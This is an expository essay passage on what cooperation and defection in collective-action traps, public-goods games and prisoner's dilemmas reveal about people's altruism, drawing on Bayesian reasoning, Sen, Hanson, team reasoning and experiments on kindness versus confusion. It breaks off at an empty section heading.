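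The limit is never this high in the public-goods game. It stays below 1 as long as a unit in the pot is worth more to the group than to its owner, so anyone who gives others full weight will contribute. The resident's weight alone doesn't determine whether she goes, because the success of the clean-up depends on how many others come. If she thought turnout would be close to the number needed, the chance that her attendance would decide the outcome might be one in a thousand. The expected benefit would then be 100, and staying at home would imply a weight below 0.01. An observer who doesn't know what turnout she expected can't tell these two cases apart.

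Voting is another act that rarely changes the outcome, but when it does, it affects the whole country. If a country has *N* citizens, the chance that one vote decides a close election is very roughly 1/*N*, while the better result benefits all *N*. The two cancel, so the expected benefit of a vote is about what the better result is worth to one average citizen. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, discusses an article in which the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that voting is worthwhile overall roughly when that average value exceeds what the voter gives up to vote.

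If the better candidate is worth $100 to the average citizen and voting takes $20 worth of time, a citizen who stays at home has a weight below 0.2. This limit depends on things the observer cannot see. If she is only 60 per cent sure which candidate is better, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, the expected benefit falls to $20 and the limit rises to 1. If she lives where one party always wins, the chance of a decisive vote is much smaller, and her absence may show nothing about how much she cares.

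She may also think that her vote can't matter anywhere. The philosopher Barnett describes a consensus among philosophers, with some exceptions, that the consequences of a single vote cannot justify casting it. A citizen who accepts this view might stay at home however much she cares about the country. But Gelman suspects that people who put the chance of a decisive vote absurdly low tend to be unenthusiastic about democracy and find the low figure convenient. An observer who accepts that she holds this belief might still ask whether she was looking for an excuse not to vote.

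### Defection as evidence

An observer can rarely work out someone's exact limit, but can still estimate how likely it is that the person cares. How much a defection should change that estimate depends on how often people who care defect, compared with people who don't care.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 people care about the others in their group and 300 do not. This is a cautious guess for the general public. Fehr and Charness report that 5 to 20 per cent of people in broad population samples tested as selfish, as did 29 to 58 per cent of students. Suppose also that 95 per cent of those who care defect, because the trap leaves them little reason to cooperate, and that everyone who does not care defects.

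Then 665 people who care defect, along with all 300 who don't care, so 68.9 per cent of the 965 defectors care. An observer who initially thought a person 70 per cent likely to care should lower that to about 69 per cent after watching her defect. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The result changes if caring people usually cooperate in the situation.

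| Share of caring people who defect | Probability that a defector cares |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 5% | 10% |

Refusing to tell a stranger the way to the station belongs near the bottom of the table. Giving directions takes a few seconds, is certain to help, and doesn't depend on anyone else. Fehr and Charness point out that such small favours are common in everyday life, although some people tend to discount them. An observer can learn far more about whether a neighbour cares about other people from these favours than from what he does for the climate.

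Dividing people into those who care and those who don't is a simplification. The player with a weight of 0.4 and one with a weight of 0.05 both count as caring in the example, though defecting in a large public-goods game would distinguish them. The 69 per cent probability therefore does not show how much the defector cares.

A single act of cooperation, by contrast, raises the estimate from 70 per cent to certainty, because all 35 people who cooperate in the example care. This depends heavily on the assumption that people who do not care never cooperate. If 1 per cent of them do, 3 join the 35, and the estimate after a cooperative act is 92 per cent. If 5 per cent do, 15 join the 35, and the estimate stays at 70 per cent, so the observer learns nothing, even though people who care cooperate just as rarely as before.

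An indifferent person might cooperate by mistake. If the most selfish move is to give nothing, nobody can err by giving less, so every mistake looks like generosity. Anderson and colleagues model such a game with people who sometimes err, and show that more errors lead to larger contributions. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, attributed the giving they observed above the selfish level to random variation and a few altruists. In Anderson and colleagues' model, people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more, so an observer should give more weight to cooperation when the cooperator gave up a lot.

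Even a deliberate sacrifice may not come from a large altruistic weight. The lake resident who does turn up would need a weight above 10 for the expected benefit to justify going, and hardly anyone counts strangers ten times as much as themselves. She more likely overestimates her chance of making a difference, enjoys taking part, or thinks she has a duty to do her share. She may well care about her neighbours, but an observer cannot measure how much by dividing the value of her morning by the expected benefit.

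### How observers judge constrained acts

People who watch others act under constraint often draw stronger conclusions than these calculations justify. In 1965 the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis argued that observers learn most about a person from an act when the person had a real choice, few other motives would explain the act, and most people would have acted differently. Defection in a large trap meets none of these conditions well, because cooperating achieves little, several motives would explain defecting, and nearly everyone defects.

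Jones and Victor Harris tested how well people allow for constraint in a 1967 study. They asked students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and judge what the writer really thought. Some readers learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that an instructor had assigned it. They rated the writer's view from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Readers who thought the writer had chosen the side rated the writer of the favourable essay at about 60 and the writer of the hostile one at about 17. Those who knew the side had been assigned still rated the two at about 44 and 23. They allowed for the assignment, but not nearly enough to rate the two writers alike.

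In 1974, Melvin Snyder and Jones found the same tendency among readers who had just written assigned essays themselves. Psychologists now call it correspondence bias, and in 1977 Lee Ross named a broader version the "fundamental attribution error." In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants in many countries, ran a version of the original essay study and found a large effect.

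Some of what the readers inferred may have been reasonable, since a student who argues fluently for a view on demand might be more sympathetic to it than average. An assigned essay also differs from a collective-action trap, where nobody orders a player to defect and she can cooperate if she accepts a worse outcome for herself. The experiments therefore make it likely that observers read too much into defection, but they don't measure by how much.

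Comments from players suggest that they see others' low contributions as a sign of selfishness. Goeree and colleagues quote several from a questionnaire that followed an earlier public-goods experiment. One participant asked who else had been in the group and added that "Greedy people suck." Another complained that the others were "basically out for themselves" and had contributed almost nothing, then admitted in brackets to having done the same. This player attributed the others' low contributions to selfishness but claimed to have been trying to make money for the whole group.

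### From inaction to indifference

The George Mason University economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan often argue that when people ignore easy ways of getting what they claim to want, they do not want it. Hanson holds that much of medicine, education, politics and charity serves purposes other than the stated ones. The 80,000 Hours interview page *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018) illustrates his view with the physicians of a dying king, who subjected him to one extreme remedy after another. Hanson suspects that, whatever they believed about medicine, they also needed everyone to see how much they cared.

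The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2018), in *Inefficient Doesn't Mean Indifferent*, reconstructed the argument in order to attack it. With its steps separated, it goes as follows:

1. People claim to want X and pursue it by doing Y.
2. They would get X if they did C.
3. C is cheap.
4. They don't do C.
5. X is therefore worth less to them than the price of C, so they do not care much about X.

Caplan considers employers who claim to want intelligent staff and look at school records to find them. Intelligence tests would do the job cheaply, but few employers use them, so Caplan concludes that employers are not after intelligence. Hanson considers people who claim to want to help the distant future and campaign for policies they think will help. They could instead save money for future generations and let it grow, but almost nobody does, so he infers that they care little about the distant future.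 Many economists reason similarly about public policy. According to *Moral interlude from The Wizard and the Prophet*, they advise looking at how people actually treat the distant future and respecting that.

The first premise can fail when Y was never an attempt to get X. Mowshowitz mentions an argument, which he tentatively attributes to the writer Gwern, that Danes must be monstrous because their subsidies to Greenland could help far more people elsewhere. Gwern replied in the comments that he had instead meant that the subsidy is too inefficient to be charity at all. A person who spends money badly on X may therefore want something else, and her spending would not show how she feels about X.

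For the second premise to support the conclusion, C must work and people must believe it works. Mowshowitz thinks most people reasonably doubt whether money saved today would help anyone in the far future. A government might confiscate it, a trustee might spend it badly, or it might replace spending that would have happened anyway. Someone who shares these doubts can care a great deal about the future and still save nothing for it. Hanson has made a similar argument about universities, which show no interest in using prediction markets to pick the students who would benefit most. The commenter agc replied that admissions officers may never have heard of prediction markets, or may object to letting strangers' bets decide who gets a place.

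The third premise fails if the observer has missed some drawbacks. An intelligence test is cheap to print, but another commenter, Satvik Beri, pointed out that using one might expose an American employer to a discrimination lawsuit. Vaniver, also a commenter, replied that Caplan has looked at the evidence and thinks this risk is too small to explain the pattern. Mowshowitz adds that asking applicants to sit a test is slightly awkward and unusual, and that such small discomforts often stop people from acting.

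The conclusion follows from the fourth premise only if people choose whatever gets them the most of what they want for what they give up. Mowshowitz denies that they do, arguing that most people don't look for the best way to achieve each of their aims and rarely do things that nobody around them does. He still agrees with Caplan that most employers don't want intelligence beyond a certain threshold, but thinks the argument fails to establish this.

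In a collective-action trap, the second premise is usually false for a simpler reason. The student would get a campus without the app only if everyone deleted it, and she can delete only her own copy. More knowledge, confidence or efficiency would not make the easy remedy available to her. Unlike Mowshowitz's other objections, which rely on human weakness, this one applies even to a perfectly rational person.

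Hanson argues that a single hidden motive that explains many puzzling habits deserves more credence than a separate innocent explanation for each, because it needs fewer assumptions. Nintil's *Ad hoc explanations* quotes and disputes this argument. The probability that all the innocent explanations are true, Hanson says, is the product of their separate probabilities, so it shrinks as the list grows. If people merely made mistakes about medicine, for example, he thinks they should buy too little of it as often as too much.

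Nintil replies that the explanations are not made up. People care about their health and their families, the body is very hard to understand, and patients and doctors both tend to overestimate how well treatments work. On charity, Nintil thinks that donors want to help particular people and never set out to do the most good possible, so it is not puzzling that they don't.

Hanson's argument from simplicity is a serious objection to excuses made up for the occasion, but it has much less force against explaining defection by the structure of a trap. Game theorists can predict that people who care moderately about each other will defect in the four-player game without any extra assumption about ignorance or bias. Indifference predicts defection only slightly better, as in the example where 100 per cent of the indifferent group and 95 per cent of the caring group defect. Hanson's account of medicine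 could itself describe a trap. If every family pays for useless treatment because holding back would look callous, their spending does not show what any of them thinks the treatment is worth.

### Long neglect and unused remedies

In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, Adam Zerner suggested that inaction becomes stronger evidence of indifference the longer it lasts. Employers might have any number of reasons for not using intelligence tests this year, but the tests have existed for a century. If they were a cheap way to get something employers badly wanted, he argued, some employers would have discovered this and others would have copied them. Mowshowitz largely agreed. When nobody adopts a remedy that is well known, easy to copy and plainly effective, he considers this much stronger evidence of indifference than a single person's failure to act.

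This is a good argument about employers, because a firm can start testing applicants on its own and keep the benefit. A century of neglect then means that employers passed up thousands of separate chances to profit from the tests. People in a collective-action trap can't profit by acting alone. A herdsman who takes a cow off the common pasture loses the income from it, and his neighbours have no reason to copy him. The pasture could stay overgrazed for a hundred years even if every herdsman would welcome a limit on the number of cows.

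The difference affects how an observer should count repeated defections. Suppose someone defects 50 times, and that a caring person would defect each time with an independent probability of 95 per cent. A caring person would then have about an 8 per cent chance of defecting all 50 times, and the estimated probability that this person cares falls from 70 per cent to about 15 per cent. But the occasions are independent only if her choice depends on something that varies each time, such as her mood. If 95 per cent of caring people always defect because the payoffs never change, 50 defections are no more informative than one, and the estimate stays at 69 per cent, where it was after the first. Long neglect is strong evidence that someone doesn't care only if she had new reasons or opportunities to cooperate and passed them all up.

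Another reply is that choices show what motivates people, not what they care about. The commenter Dacyn proposed this reading of revealed preference on the same page, and observed that people can care about things that hardly motivate them. This is close to the distinction between a value and a preference. It also makes Hanson's conclusion no longer insulting, because someone can be sincere in saying she cares about the far future even if her behaviour shows that the thought of it seldom moves her to act.

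Hanson might accept this. In the passages that Nintil quotes, he and his co-author use "motive" for a purpose that a habit serves, and do not say how aware people are of it. But what motivates someone also depends on what she can achieve. The lake resident's concern for her neighbours does not lead her to join a hopeless clean-up, but it might if she knew that turnout was close to the number needed. An observer who had decided that her neighbours' welfare does not motivate her would then predict her behaviour wrongly.

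Another commenter, Dagon, argued that caring is always relative, so "they don't care about X" can only mean that they care about other things more than they admit. Mowshowitz objected that people do not have a fixed amount of concern to divide up, and that saying someone doesn't care is a much stronger accusation than saying they care less than they claim. The formula for the limit supports his second point, because a defector's weight may be lower than her speeches suggest and still be well above 0.

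Hanson's side could still ask why people who dislike a trap do so little to get out of it. The student could campaign for a ban on the app, but campaigning is usually a collective-action problem too. Suppose her university has 10,000 students, a ban would be worth $50 to each, and a serious campaigner spends $100 worth of time to raise the chance of a ban by one in a thousand. The student's own expected gain is 5 cents and the other students' is about $500, so she will campaign only if her altruistic weight is above about 0.2, twice the average that Goeree and colleagues estimated.

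All the students would still be better off if they shared the work. If efforts simply add up, 1,000 campaigners could make the ban certain at a total cost of $100,000, which is $10 per student for a benefit worth $50 to each. The students who want the ban are therefore in a second trap, and their failure to campaign is weak evidence of how much they care, for the same reason that their use of the app is.

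Failing to cooperate is stronger evidence of how little someone cares when helping takes less time or money. Suppose someone brings a petition to the student's door, signing takes a dollar's worth of her time, and her signature raises the chance of a ban by one in ten thousand. The expected benefit to the others is about $50. If she believes all this and still refuses to sign, she either gives her classmates' interests less than about 0.02 of the weight she gives her own or does not want the ban.

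## What cooperating shows: sympathy, duty and reasoning as a group

A player who cooperates gives something up, so her move looks like better evidence of what she cares about than a defection. If the payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma are dollars, Row loses $1 by cooperating and gains Column $2, whatever Column does. An observer who assumes that Row weighs her loss against Column's gain will conclude that her altruistic weight is above 0.5. But people can also cooperate out of duty, as members of a group or because they follow a rule, without weighing the other player's gain.

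### Acting on preferences one does not have

Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that people in a prisoner's dilemma may act as if they had different preferences, and as a result do better by their actual ones. Suppose Row and Column each care only about their own payoff, but both follow a rule of acting as if the other's payoff mattered as much. The next table shows the sum of the two payoffs in each cell, which is the number both players would act on.

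| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5 | 4 |

Cooperating now looks better to each player whatever the other does, so both cooperate and each gets 3. Even by their actual preferences, which are selfish, this is better than the 2 each would have got by acting on them. An economist who inferred their preferences from their moves would give both an altruistic weight above 0.5, when the true weight is 0.

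The rule benefits them only if both follow it. If Column follows it, Row could get 4 by breaking it, so each player has a selfish reason to want the rule but none to obey it. In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply a reason to obey with "constrained maximisation", a policy of cooperating with people who are likely to cooperate in return. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that the policy is incompatible with orthodox game theory, and that attempts to make sense of it either reduce to the orthodox view or conflict with that view's basic concepts.

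Sen's point about inference still holds despite this objection, because it requires only that people follow such rules, whether or not doing so is rational. Parents teach children to take turns and clear up after themselves, and adults who still do both may never have asked whether doing so benefits them.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticises economic models for portraying people as self-seeking egoists, and traces this portrayal partly to how economists define their terms. If whatever a person chooses counts as what she prefers, and her utility is just a number representing that preference, then consistent egoists, altruists and political militants all maximise their own utility "in this enchanted world of definitions". Others besides economists treat choice as the only guide to attitudes. Sen recalls a literature examination in Calcutta that asked him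 to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and then asked which of them he would choose. In his view, a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one.

He distinguished two ways concern for others can affect a choice. A person feels sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own. She acts from commitment when she follows a principle or duty even though another act would leave her better off, counting any effect of other people's welfare on her own. If the thought of torture makes her ill and she protests to relieve her distress, she acts from sympathy. If the thought doesn't make her feel worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she acts from commitment.

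Sen's other example involves two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. If the first boy had been acting from sympathy, he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large apple. His annoyance suggests that he was only prepared to be polite. Either motive would have led him to pick the small apple, so the evidence for commitment comes from his complaint.

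Sen later separated three assumptions that economists often make together. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains them: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances, her only goal is her own welfare, and she bases her choices entirely on her own goals. The residents of the polluted lake could violate any of the three. One resident goes to the clean-up because it upsets her to see her neighbours' children fall ill, so her welfare depends on theirs. A second wants the children to be well even though their health doesn't affect how she feels, so she has a goal beyond her own welfare. A third doesn't much care about the lake and would rather stay in bed, but she goes because the residents agreed to share the work. On Sen's account, she is not acting on her own goals.

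Osmani says Gary Becker persuaded some economists to drop the first assumption, but that they usually keep the other two. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, finds Sen's description of people who break the third assumption strikingly similar to his earlier description of people who act on an as-if ranking.

All three residents look alike to someone watching from the shore. An altruistic weight describes the first two reasonably well, since they should be keener to go when their help would do more good, but it badly describes the third, who would go whether the lake had 50 neighbours or 50,000.

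### A ranking of rankings

People also have opinions about their own preferences. Sen mentions someone who wishes he liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. He proposed that a person can rank her own preference ranking against others she might have had. As Osmani puts it, a rational person would ask whether she really likes her preferences or would want different ones.

Row might have the selfish ranking, in which exploiting a cooperator comes first, but wish she had the assurance game ranking, in which mutual cooperation comes first and she would still defect against a defector. She might also think it foolish to cooperate even with defectors. If she defects, she acts on her selfish ranking while regretting that she has it. Her cooperation, however, may reflect the ranking she would like to have.

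A person's ranking of preference rankings seems closer to what she values than her ordinary preferences are, because she would use it to explain what sort of person she wants to be. One move in a game can't reveal this ranking. Her attempts to change her own habits, such as throwing away her cigarettes or selling her car so that she has to take the bus, are better evidence.

### Whether duty belongs inside preference

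Hausman thinks Sen's examples show something about motives but don't show that people act against their preferences. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he calls a preference a "total subjective comparative evaluation". It is comparative because it ranks one alternative against another, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. It is total because it includes every motive for choosing, including duty. If Jill ranks some plans by how much she would enjoy them and again by how much they would help her uncle, she has two partial rankings. Her preference is her ranking after she takes both into account, along with any promises she has made. She need not have thought hard about it, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

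Hausman has a practical reason for including duty in preferences. Economists explain choices by preferences, beliefs and constraints. If moral commitments could change a person's choice without changing her preferences, knowing all three would not be enough to predict what she will do.

On Hausman's view, if Row understands the game and cooperates because she promised to, she prefers to cooperate, all things considered. An observer can infer that preference, but not that cooperating benefits her or that she feels anything for Column. Sen thinks an observer can't safely infer even the preference, since Row may have followed a rule against her own ranking. They disagree partly about the word "preference". Both accept that a person may keep a promise even when doing so makes her worse off, so neither would conclude from Row's cooperation that she is better off. In *Rational Fools*, Sen worried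 that a single ranking has to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual behaviour. Hausman avoids this confusion by using his ranking only to explain what she chooses.

The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a different doubt in 2005. He accepted that a person can make other people's welfare one of her goals, as the second lake resident does, but he could not see how anyone could deliberately act on goals that are not her own. Acting deliberately means pursuing a goal in light of one's beliefs, so if Row sets out to advance Column's goals, advancing them has become one of her own goals.

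Sen replied with the example of a passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. The man beside her asks her to lower the shade so he can see his computer game better. She thinks the game is a waste of his time, but she lowers the shade. Sen holds that the passenger limits the pursuit of her own goals out of respect for her neighbour, without adopting the goal that he play. Pettit's supporters could answer that she has the goal of being considerate.

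Her later behaviour could show which description is more useful. If she wanted him to enjoy his game, she would lend him a charger when his battery ran low, but if she was only leaving him free to do as he liked, she might be relieved when it died. Similarly, a player who cooperates because she wants Column to have more money should be willing to help him in other ways, while one who is respecting a rule may do only what the rule requires.

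### "What should we do?"

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory in which a player can treat herself as part of a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of the usual "What should I do, given what the other player will do?" She finds the best combination of moves for the group and does her part in it.

A game called Hi-Lo shows why they thought the usual question was inadequate. Two players separately choose Hi or Lo. If both choose Hi they get $2 each, if both choose Lo they get $1 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Hi seems obviously right, but Row should choose it only if she expects Column to, and he should choose it only if he expects her to. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, and the usual question doesn't rule it out. A team reasoner can choose Hi immediately, because the best plan for the pair is for both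 to choose Hi.

Altruism would not help here. If each player valued the other's money as much as her own, she would value two Hi's at $4 and two Lo's at $2, but Lo would still be the best reply to Lo. Team reasoning therefore differs from caring about the other player. But choosing Hi doesn't prove that people reason as a team. A player who thought her partner was equally likely to choose either option would also pick Hi, without thinking about a team.

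In the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, the two players' payoffs total 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. A team that wants the largest total therefore tells both members to cooperate. A member who follows this plan may still give no weight to the other player's money when she acts for herself.

The two theories differ when Row doubts that Column is reasoning in the same way. In Bacharach's version, a member allows for the chance that others won't do their part and still chooses what is best for the group. Cooperating adds $1 to the total in this game whatever the other player does, so Row would cooperate even if Column were likely to defect. In Sugden's version, members aim to benefit everyone involved and need some assurance that the others will do their part. A lone cooperator gets $1 instead of the $2 from mutual defection, so Row cooperates only if she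 trusts Column. If she does cooperate, an observer could infer that she expects him to cooperate and that she sees the two of them as partners.

Bacharach thought that whether people ask "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" depends on how they frame the situation, and that they do not usually choose the frame. The same person might cooperate with a colleague and defect against a stranger on the same day, with no change in how much she cares about either. If he is right, a cooperative act may be better evidence of how the situation looked to her than of any lasting preference.

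### "What if everyone did the same?"

The economist John Roemer describes another kind of reasoning, which he calls Kantian after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Row picks the move she would most like both players to make. She cooperates because she would get 3 if both cooperated and only 2 if both defected. Her preferences may be entirely selfish, since both numbers are her own payoffs. Roemer extends the idea to choices of amount, such as how much to fish. A fisherman who reasons this way asks whether he would want every boat on the lake to fish a tenth more, and holds back if he would not.

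Binmore's mother asked him this question, and he would still object that he is not everybody. Roemer offers Kantian reasoning as an account of how people manage to cooperate when they trust each other to reason alike. He doesn't claim that one person's restraint causes others to show restraint.

In 2013, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull modelled people who reason this way only to a degree. Row gives a weight *k* to what she would get if Column copied her move, and 1 − *k* to what she would get given Column's actual move. If Column cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to Row, and defecting is worth 4(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, or 4 − 2*k*. If Column defects, cooperating is worth (1 − *k*) + 3*k*, or 1 + 2*k*, and defecting is worth 2. In both cases she cooperates when *k* is above 0.5. An altruist cooperates in this game when her altruistic weight is above 0.5, so no number of one-shot plays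 of the standard game would distinguish the two.

Alger and Weibull also showed that, under certain assumptions, evolution favours this kind of preference when people tend to meet others of their own type. The stronger that tendency, the larger the weight *k* that evolution favours.

In the lake example, a purely Kantian resident and an altruist can act differently. When turnout is poor, an altruist would need a weight above 10 to attend. The Kantian resident attends anyway, because she considers only that everyone would be 1 better off if everyone went.

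An observer who knew that the two loud neighbours reasoned in this way could infer from their turning the music down that the wall between them was thin. But the observer could not tell from the quiet alone how they were reasoning.

### Several motives for one act

Altruism alone probably explains only a small part of the cooperation in the standard game. Players moved only by altruism would need an altruistic weight above 0.5 to cooperate, and the highest weight Goeree, Holt and Laury listed for their students was 0.45. Yet Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is rough because the two groups played different games, but the gap is wide enough that other motives could play a large part.

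| Motive | Why Row cooperates | What could make her defect |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Column's $2 matters more to her than her own $1 | Her cooperation would bring Column only $1 |
| Duty | She promised Column that she would | Column releases her from the promise |
| Team reasoning | Cooperating is her part in the best plan for the pair | She stops seeing Column as a partner |
| Expected reciprocity | She expects Column to repay her in later rounds | She learns that this is the last round |
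| Error | She misread the payoffs | Someone explains them to her |

Suppose that, of 100 players, 4 would cooperate from altruism, 14 from duty, 10 as team reasoners, 16 because they expect something in return and 6 by mistake. The other 50 would defect. Before Row moves, the chance that she is one of the dutiful players is 14 per cent. Once she has cooperated, it is 28 per cent. The chance of every other motive in the table also doubles, so duty is still three and a half times as likely as altruism. Her cooperation rules out the motives that lead to defection but doesn't help an observer choose among the rest. To do that, the observer has to change the situation in one of the ways listed in the last column, as many experimenters have tried to do.

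### How excuses reveal a preference

Someone who cooperates to look good, or to live up to her own standards, may reveal that motive when she has an excuse not to cooperate. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, formalizes this idea. In the model, a person has a true preference, which she would act on if she never had to justify herself. She also has in mind a set of rankings that a good and reasonable person might hold. From any menu, she considers only the options that at least one of these rankings puts first, and picks the one she truly likes best.

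Ridout applies the model to a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, in which people chose between two rooms where films were playing. One room was empty, and the other had a person in a wheelchair in it. People typically chose the empty room when the films were different, but typically did not when both rooms showed the same film. With different films, a person who wanted to avoid the stranger could claim to be choosing the film.

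The experiment offered only pairs of options. Ridout imagines what one such person would choose from each pair and then from all three options together.

| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| Film 1 alone, or film 2 alone | Film 1 alone |
| Film 1 alone, or film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger |
| Film 2 alone, or film 1 with the stranger | Film 2 alone |
| All three | Film 2 alone |

The first three choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them, but Ridout's model still lets an observer recover the true preference. If a person passes over an option he likes at least as much as the one he picks, he must think he could not justify picking it, and removing it from the menu would not change his choice. So if removing an option does change his choice, he could have justified picking it from that menu or any smaller one, and he passed it over because he liked something else better.

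Removing film 2 from the full menu changes his choice to film 1 with the stranger, so he could have justified film 2. He chose film 1 alone over film 2 in the first pair, so he prefers film 1 alone. Removing the seat beside the stranger from the full menu changes his choice from film 2 to film 1 alone, so he could have justified that seat too. He chose film 2 over that seat in the third pair, so he prefers film 2. His true ranking is therefore film 1 alone, then film 2 alone, then film 1 with the stranger. An older model of rationalisation, by Cherepanov and colleagues, would not rule out that he likes sitting with the stranger best.

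The same method could reveal a reluctant cooperator. Suppose a lake resident goes to the clean-up when she would otherwise stay in bed, but skips it to watch her cousin's football match. She would rather stay in bed than watch football, yet she goes to the match when all three options are open. By Ridout's reasoning, the clean-up is at the bottom of her true ranking, even though she has attended one.

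This works only because her choices are inconsistent. If she went to the clean-up whatever else was on offer, her choices would fit a single ranking, and Ridout's definition would allow any true preference. She might love clean-ups, or she might hate them and think that no excuse is good enough. The observer would then have to find a setting where she feels less need to justify herself. Ridout cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out. Even in such a setting, a person may feel some pressure to behave well.

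Asking one person about many menus can also distort the evidence, because people try to look consistent from one answer to the next. Haisley and Weber found that people were more willing to take a large prize and leave a stranger with a gamble over small prizes when the odds of the gamble were unknown. They could tell themselves that the odds might be good. Those who had just shown that they disliked unknown odds tended not to use this excuse. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (Ridout, 2021) therefore proposes detecting gaps between preference and choice by comparing different people who face different menus.

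Ridout's model calls the resident's ranking of bed, football and clean-up "true", but by Hausman's definition it is only partial, because it omits her need for a justification, which affects what she does. It may also be further from her values than the rankings she thinks a good person could hold. She may dislike picking litter out of cold water but go because she believes a decent neighbour would, and she would give that belief as her reason. The model treats her the same as a neighbour who goes for fear of gossip. If she still went when nobody would know, fear of gossip would be a poor explanation.

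## What public-goods experiments have found about motives

Experimenters can change who gains from a contribution, what players know and how the game pays them, then see whether people still give. Most start from something like the four-player public-goods game, repeated for about ten rounds. Players typically begin by giving around half of what they have and give less over time. In *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation experiment, players who received a sham treatment gave an average of 4.93 units in the first round and 3.14 in the tenth, and expected others to give 6.18 and 3.11.

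People who care about each other could produce this decline. Suppose three of the four players each give what the other three gave on average in the round before, and the fourth is a free rider, who gives nothing but shares the benefits. If the three start at 12 units, they give 8 in the second round, about 5 in the third and fewer than 4 in the fourth. They still care as much as they did at the start, but each has adjusted to what the others gave.

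Selfish people could also produce a decline in contributions if they don't realise at first that they would earn more by keeping everything. Their early contributions would be mistakes, which they would make less often as they learned. Kindness and confusion would lead to much the same decline, so experimenters have tried to remove one or the other.

### Kindness or confusion

James Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, kept the rules for contributing but paid some players by their rank in the group instead of by the amount they earned. In the four-player game, a player who gives a unit falls one unit relative to everyone else, so giving can never raise her pay when only rank counts. Nor can it raise the group's total pay, because the prizes add up to the same sum whatever anyone does. A player who understood this and valued other people's money less than her own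 would keep everything.

The blog post *kindness or confusion in public good* (2017) summarises the average contributions.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | just over 50% | 30% |
| Pay by rank | 30% | about 5% |
| Difference | about 20 points | about 25 points |

If contributions under rank pay are mistakes, mistakes account for more than half of first-round giving in the ordinary game but only about a sixth of last-round giving. The difference in giving between the two versions hardly changes from the first round to the last. A player's last contribution is therefore better evidence of kindness than her first. Over the whole experiment, Andreoni attributed about half of all cooperation to people who understood free riding and chose to give anyway.

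The subtraction works only if players are equally confused in both versions. Paying by rank might make it easier for players to notice that giving puts them behind, or it might make them more competitive. Andreoni also ran a version in which players saw their ranks but received ordinary pay, to check whether the rankings alone changed their choices.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) tested for confusion more directly by having people play with computers. The players knew that no other person would gain from their contributions, so concern for others gave them no reason to contribute. They still contributed about half as much as people playing with other people. Houser and Kurzban attributed these contributions to confusion, and their estimate of the share of giving that confusion explains was close to Andreoni's.

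Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, studied the decline in contributions rather than their level. They withheld the information players needed to understand the game, so players could learn only by trying different amounts. This learning explained 41 per cent of the change in contributions in an ordinary game, which they treated as a lower bound. A related paper, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), found that simple learning could not reproduce the pattern that economists attribute to people responding to each other's contributions. It also questioned the common claim that confused players make a group look more cooperative than it is.

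Confusion can make players look either more or less generous than they are. A player may give because she doesn't see that she would earn more by keeping her money, and a kind player may keep her money because she doesn't see that the group would gain if she gave it.

### Conditional cooperators

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tried to distinguish selfish players from pessimistic ones, which is difficult because a player's contribution normally depends on what she expects from the others. They asked 44 students to fill in a table stating how much they would give if the other three players gave an average of 0 units, 1 unit, and so on up to 20. Each student also chose an ordinary contribution. One randomly chosen player in each group then contributed the amount her table listed for the average of the other three players' ordinary contributions. Students had a reason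 to fill in the table carefully because it could affect how much money they received. Their expectations no longer mattered because each entry specified what the others gave.

About half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About a third were free riders, who wrote 0 in every row. Later samples look similar. In the brain-stimulation experiment, 53.6 per cent of the players who received sham stimulation were conditional cooperators and 21.4 per cent were free riders.

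A fixed altruistic weight does not predict this rising table. In the four-player game, a player would write 20 in every row if their weight were above 0.5 and 0 if it were lower. Dislike of being ahead can produce a rising table only if it is nearly twice as strong as the average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Many conditional cooperators must therefore dislike being ahead unusually strongly, or be returning a favour, following a norm or misunderstanding the game.

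### Contributions that help nobody

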